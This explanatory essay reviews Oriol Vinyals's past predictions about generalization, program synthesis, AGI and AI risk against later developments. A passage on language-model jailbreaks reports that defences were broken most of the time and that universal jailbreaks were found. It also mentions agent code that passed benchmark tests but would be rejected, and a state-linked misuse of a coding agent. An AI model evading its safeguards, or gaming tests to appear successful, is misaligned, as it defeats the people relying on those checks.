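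He slightly overestimated the reliability of programs, though, since writing one does not prove that it works. Programmers had relied on Java's standard sorting routine for years when, in 2015, Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove it correct and discovered that it could crash on certain very long lists.

### Networks that write programs

Vinyals returned to this idea at the end of the interview, when Fridman asked where the next big breakthrough might be. He said deep learning had to be combined with program synthesis, in which a machine writes programs, and he then worked on this himself.

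Vinyals was a senior author of the 2022 paper on AlphaCode, a DeepMind language model that wrote programs for competitions. The model produced up to a million attempts at a problem. DeepMind's system ran them on the examples in the question, which eliminated about 99%, then grouped the rest by how they behaved and submitted at most ten. AlphaCode ranked around the middle of the human competitors. The team found that in existing collections of programming problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed every test were still wrong. Adding more tests reduced this to 4%.

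Vinyals also co-authored AlphaDev (2023), which found faster ways to sort. AlphaDev was a game-playing neural network, not a language model. Each move added one machine instruction to a routine, and DeepMind rewarded the network for routines that were correct and fast. Its routine for three numbers needed 17 instructions instead of 18, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines. A routine like this only compares numbers and moves them, so it treats 7, 2, 5 the same as 700, 200, 500. Anyone can therefore confirm that it works for all possible inputs, which is the guarantee Vinyals wanted, by trying 13 cases: six orders with three different numbers, six with two equal, and one with all three equal.

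Coding agents, language models that write, run and correct software, now do this routinely, but usually with tests instead of proofs. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

The closest match to the sorting example is an Anthropic project that Vinyals had no part in. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. The researchers converted those tests into exact statements about every input up to 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote the proofs. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's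 *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way.

Claude's proofs could be reliable even if Claude was not. Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that a proof checker, a small program that people have verified, rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. Anthropic used the same arrangement in mathematics for *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), in which Claude wrote 13 million lines of computer-checked proof in 11 days.

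According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees for software cover only 239 specific entry points on a modelled computer and mostly rule out crashes and memory errors. A sorting program that returned every list unsorted would satisfy these guarantees. OpenNET mentions one stronger result, a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, matches its published specification.

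This evidence supports two readings of what Vinyals said. One is that he was right, because the guarantees come from programs and proof checkers, and no amount of data has given a neural network a guarantee of its own. The other is that he underestimated scale, because the models that write these programs and proofs are scaled-up sequence models with reinforcement learning added, and nobody had to build discrete reasoning into the network.

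The two readings differ on whether a network that writes a correct sorting program has generalized. In a practical sense it has, because the user gets a method that works on every list, including lists unlike any in the training data. Vinyals described someone asking for a sorting algorithm and getting code instead of a neural network, which is how people now use these models. So he seems to have been right that producing code was the remedy, but too pessimistic about how far scale would go toward achieving it.

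### Adversarial examples today

The remedy does not apply to the problem he started with. Researchers can prove that a program sorts correctly because "sorted" has an exact definition, but nobody has written an exact definition of what a panda looks like.

Progress on images has been slow. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues studied a standard test of small photos, on which the best networks score nearly 100%. When an attacker could change each pixel slightly, their best network scored 74%. They estimated that accuracy would rise slowly with more computing power and level off near 90%, and that scaling alone was an impractical way to get much further. People also scored only about 90%, because some of the attacks had changed what the picture showed. Vinyals had said people would never be fooled by such images, which was a bit too strong.

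Game-playing programs have the same weakness. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games by getting it to make a particular mistake. A strong amateur then learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but hardly any of them resembled these.

With language models, attackers mostly look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 recently published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, though most had been reported to stop almost every attack in their original tests. Two months later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, for every system it had tested, it had found a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests. Finding one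 had become harder, taking ten minutes for one model but over seven hours for another released six months later.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent about 1,700 hours attacking its newest safeguards without finding a jailbreak of that kind. The safeguards monitor the conversation and block dangerous answers, which makes the whole system harder to abuse, but the underlying language model can still be fooled.

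## Has the general AI he described arrived, and how did he judge its timing and risk?

Vinyals's idea of general AI came from the same worry about generalization. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he said AGI is often not very well defined, so he had tried to think of a result that would start to convince him. He chose a system that takes on new problems "without the need to kind of restart the process", which he said would be a nice way to define "some form of AGI".

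AlphaStar was not the general AI Vinyals described. Its training method was general, and he thought it would work for almost any video game, but the weights it produced for one StarCraft race were useless even for another. To move from Protoss to Terran, the team had to train a new network from scratch. Someone who has played all the other Atari games gets good at a new one quickly, and Vinyals wanted a machine to learn new problems as fast as a person does. It also felt wrong to him that a network trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photos, failed on MNIST, a much simpler set of handwritten digits. He hoped for a single network, or nearly one, that could classify photos and also generate speech when asked.

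Vinyals could see "this first step", a network that clearly learns how to learn, happening "relatively soon". He did not expect the single network that year and was not sure how close it was. Fridman proposed a harder test, in which a system would go from StarCraft to Wikipedia and back, and Vinyals said that felt "quite hard and far". He gave no date for AGI and admitted he was confused about what people meant by it. He thought progress would come faster once somebody built a good benchmark, as had happened with ImageNet.

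### Learning from a prompt

In 2019 researchers mostly tested meta-learning, or learning how to learn, on recognizing new kinds of object. Vinyals had helped build a network that did this in 2016. It was given a few labelled photos of things that were not in its training data, then a new photo to label. It turned each photo into a vector, measured the similarity c between the new photo and each labelled one, and gave each label a probability proportional to e^c. If the new photo had a similarity of 0.9 to a lemur and 0.2 to an okapi, the network would put the chance of a lemur at e^0.9/(e^0.9 + e^0.2), or 67%. Its weights stayed the same throughout, but it could only label pictures.

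GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper 13 months after the interview, could do this with many kinds of task. A user described the task in the prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model attempted it with its weights unchanged. Researchers call this in-context learning. GPT-3 got 34% of three-digit additions right when the prompt contained only the question, and 80% when it included solved examples. The researchers also made up a noun, explaining that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and the model used it in a sensible sentence about an excited child. But it did much worse on harder tasks, getting only 9% of five-digit additions right even with examples.

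The GPT-3 paper leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The difference matters for Vinyals's definition, which was about problems that are really new, though it may not matter much to a user who only wants the task done.

When Vinyals returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2022, Fridman suggested that GPT-3 had solved meta-learning as people used to define it. Vinyals agreed, and said it had also expanded the term's meaning. He compared a prompt to one of the oldest methods in machine learning, nearest neighbour, which gives each new case the label of the closest stored example. In both methods, the user supplies new knowledge without further training the system. So if text tasks count, his first step did come relatively soon.

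The problem he raised about handwritten digits took longer to solve. In 2021 OpenAI trained a network called CLIP on pictures and captions from the web. It matched a well-known classifier on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled photos, but it read only 88% of the MNIST digits correctly, which is worse than a simple statistical method applied to the raw pixels.

### One set of weights

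In May 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single network of about 1.2 billion weights that could hold a conversation, caption photos, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It was a sequence model that took in words, pictures, button presses and the positions of robot joints. For games and robots, it learned mostly by imitating recordings of DeepMind agents that had each been trained for a single job. It reached at least half of the expert's score on about 450 of 604 tasks.

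Vinyals, who worked on Gato, told Fridman that it was "not the end, it's the beginning". Gato usually performed worse than the agents it had learned from. He hoped that in a bigger model, text from the internet would help with Atari and vice versa, but the team had not really seen this happen.

Gato was also poor at picking up a new task without more training, which Vinyals had asked for in 2019. Recordings of games and robots were too long to fit in its prompt, so the team had to adjust its weights for each new task. DeepMind kept four tasks out of training to see whether experience helped. On one of them, the Atari game Boxing, Gato's earlier training gave it no clear advantage over a network trained from scratch, whereas a person who had played all the other Atari games would be expected to learn it faster.

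DeepMind built Flamingo, another of its 2022 models, by freezing the weights of the language model Chinchilla and adding about 10 billion new ones that let it take in images. Users could then teach it new tasks with pictures in the prompt. Vinyals liked reusing weights because it resembled how software engineers build on existing libraries instead of rewriting them. But he did not know how to replace Chinchilla with a better language model and keep what had been built on top of it. He thought something fundamental was missing. Companies were still training new models from scratch every few months, and he said he would have made the same complaint three, six or ten years earlier.

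The network that handles both photos and speech arrived in 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model trained in a single process to take in and produce text, images and sound. Google's Gemini models gained similar abilities. In May 2026 Vinyals and three other leaders of Gemini discussed its newest version, Omni, in a conversation published by The Transcript Desk as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Omni also generates and edits video, for which Google had previously used a separate model. Their host, a colleague at Google DeepMind, was surprised by how much effort it takes to merge abilities into one model, because improving one often worsens another.

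The Gemini team can also use distillation to keep some of what an old model learned, even when it discards the weights. In this method, which Vinyals developed with Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean, a small network learns to copy the outputs of a large one. Vinyals's group said that each new version of Gemini's small, cheap model, Flash, had matched or beaten the previous version of the large model, though better methods probably explain part of that.

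### New games at human speed

Vinyals's Atari example had no proper benchmark until March 2026, when the nonprofit ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3. It has 135 new game-like environments, some of which ARC Prize keeps private. A player sees a coloured grid and gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

ARC Prize scores players on how many actions they need. At launch, the score for a level was (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number taken by the second-best human tester. An AI that needed ten times as many actions as that person scored 1%. This turned out to be too strict in places. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest possible action count out of reach.

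The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, as ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Within months, GPT-6 Astra had reached a best score of 99.9% on semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It did this by turning each unfamiliar game into a short set of logical rules, and it invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. By mid-November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 98%.

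Smaller models are far below this level. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI test, which uses static puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to explore a game and learn from what happens.

GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on its memory. With the same weights, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

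These results meet Vinyals's demand for human speed if we count moves. They don't test quick reactions, because the games don't advance until the player moves. Companies could practise on the public games and build similar ones, so some of the improvement between spring and autumn may have come from preparing for this kind of test. The private games make it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers. The models had prior experience of games in general, but so did the person in Vinyals's example.

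StarCraft II is harder in this respect because the game keeps running while the player thinks. In 2022 Vinyals hoped that in five years, or perhaps ten, people would be able to teach a trained model to play it through conversation and by giving it the game's Wikipedia page. He did not expect it to play as well as AlphaStar. In late 2023 a group of researchers tried something similar by converting the game into text. GPT-3.5 chose what to build and when to attack, while hand-written scripts moved the units, and it could beat the built-in bot at the "Harder" setting. AlphaStar could beat the stronger elite bot after imitation alone. A current model would surely plan better than GPT-3.5, which is very old now. But a model that takes ten seconds to make each decision would miss 220 steps of the game each time, so it would still need scripts or a much faster network to control a battle.

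### Would he call it AGI?

In 2022 Vinyals said he was convinced that AI would reach human level within his lifetime. He thought imitation could probably get it there, but that going far beyond people would need reinforcement learning. He was less sure about that step because it is hard to define a reward for being generally intelligent. He expected the path to AGI to look more like a system with 20% of expert performance on every task than like another record at chess.

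By May 2026 he was more positive. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that if he had seen today's models seven years earlier, he would probably have called them AGI. However, he thought they still could not learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. That month he also told Unsupervised Learning that AGI may in some meaningful sense already be here, although people keep changing what counts as AGI.

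He first spoke to Fridman almost exactly seven years earlier, and he has partly raised his own standard since then. In 2019 he asked for a network that solves a new problem when it sees one, at the speed of a person, and the best models now do this for a wide range of problems. He did not ask for scientific breakthroughs then. But he already wanted systems to learn from experience. He wanted them to stop throwing away their weights, and a model that forgets a game as soon as the conversation ends has to learn it again next time. Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese account of the Unsupervised Learning interview, reports that he cares most about whether models can learn new rules, adapt to new environments and get better through experience, which is very close to what he wanted in 2019.

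Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, uses a similar criterion but judges language models much more harshly. According to The Decoder, he argues that real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, and that current language models therefore aren't intelligent. LeCun said this before models did well on ARC-AGI-3. Those scores count against the claim that language models can't handle new problems, unless "without prior training" also rules out general experience, in which case people would fail the test too.

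Continual learning, which means learning after deployment without losing earlier skills, is difficult because a network uses the same weights for many things. Training it on something new can damage what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Storing a separate copy of the model for each user also takes too much space to be practical. If a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, copies for a million users would fill 100 million gigabytes, while a megabyte of notes for each user would fill only 1,000 gigabytes. Vinyals argued on Unsupervised Learning that keeping memories in something like a file system is more practical than building them into the weights when a model serves so many people.

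Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants to change a model's weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and describes plans for agents that never stop learning from their own experience. He thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence.

Files work well for facts, such as which version of a program a customer uses, but they may work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. A pianist who wrote pages of notes about a difficult piece would still have to practise it. But GPT-6 Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% shows how much a model can gain from better memory alone, so files and longer prompts could achieve more than Sutton expects. They would not have to work exactly like human learning to meet Vinyals's definition.

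The Gemini leaders were less satisfied with progress in how models learn than with progress elsewhere. In the conversation The Transcript Desk published, one of the four said he had expected more progress on continual learning by now. Another estimated that models need about a thousand times as much data as a capable person, who might hear a billion words in a lifetime while a model trains on trillions. A colleague objected that evolution has already done some of a person's training. So a model can learn a new game as quickly as a person, but only after far more preparation. They hoped that within a year a model would improve through use by updating a store of knowledge, without changing its weights.

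### How worried was he?

In 2019, Vinyals told Fridman he was sceptical that AI posed an existential threat in the near future. "I hope I'm not wrong", he added, "but I'm not concerned". He hoped that the benefits would outweigh the dangers over the long term, and he wanted researchers to stay vigilant and leave enough time to prevent problems or change direction. Other threats to the planet frightened him more, though he had more power over AI. He was beginning to read about AI safety but had not yet contributed to the field, and he thought people should prepare for misuse. He said society had dealt with the dangers of earlier technologies to some extent, and he hoped it could do so again.

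His view had not changed much by 2022. He was pleased that AI conferences now held many more workshops on safety and ethics, and he did not think the field had started on this work too late. Fridman asked whether robots would outnumber people, and Vinyals said he would not be happy with more than one robot per person.

There has been no AI catastrophe since 2019, so Vinyals was right not to expect one soon, but that is weak evidence about how large the risk was or is now. Misuse has become a serious problem. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The agent did most of the work, and only a few of the attacks succeeded. Vinyals had said people should prepare for this kind of harm, which is far short of the existential threat Fridman had asked about.

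Vinyals's work has moved closer to self-improving AI, which worries many safety researchers. In August 2026 he left Google (Constantin, 2026, *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*) to found Discovery Loop with Jeff Dean, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat. The company aims to automate scientific research, starting with machine learning, and will use the results to improve its own technology. Dean (2026) reported in *Our Seed Round* that its agents had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops by December.

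If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, people may have less time to notice a danger and respond. Vinyals's optimism in 2019 depended on having that time. The same automation could also speed up safety research, but only if companies choose to use it for that, and Dean's announcement includes no plan to do so.
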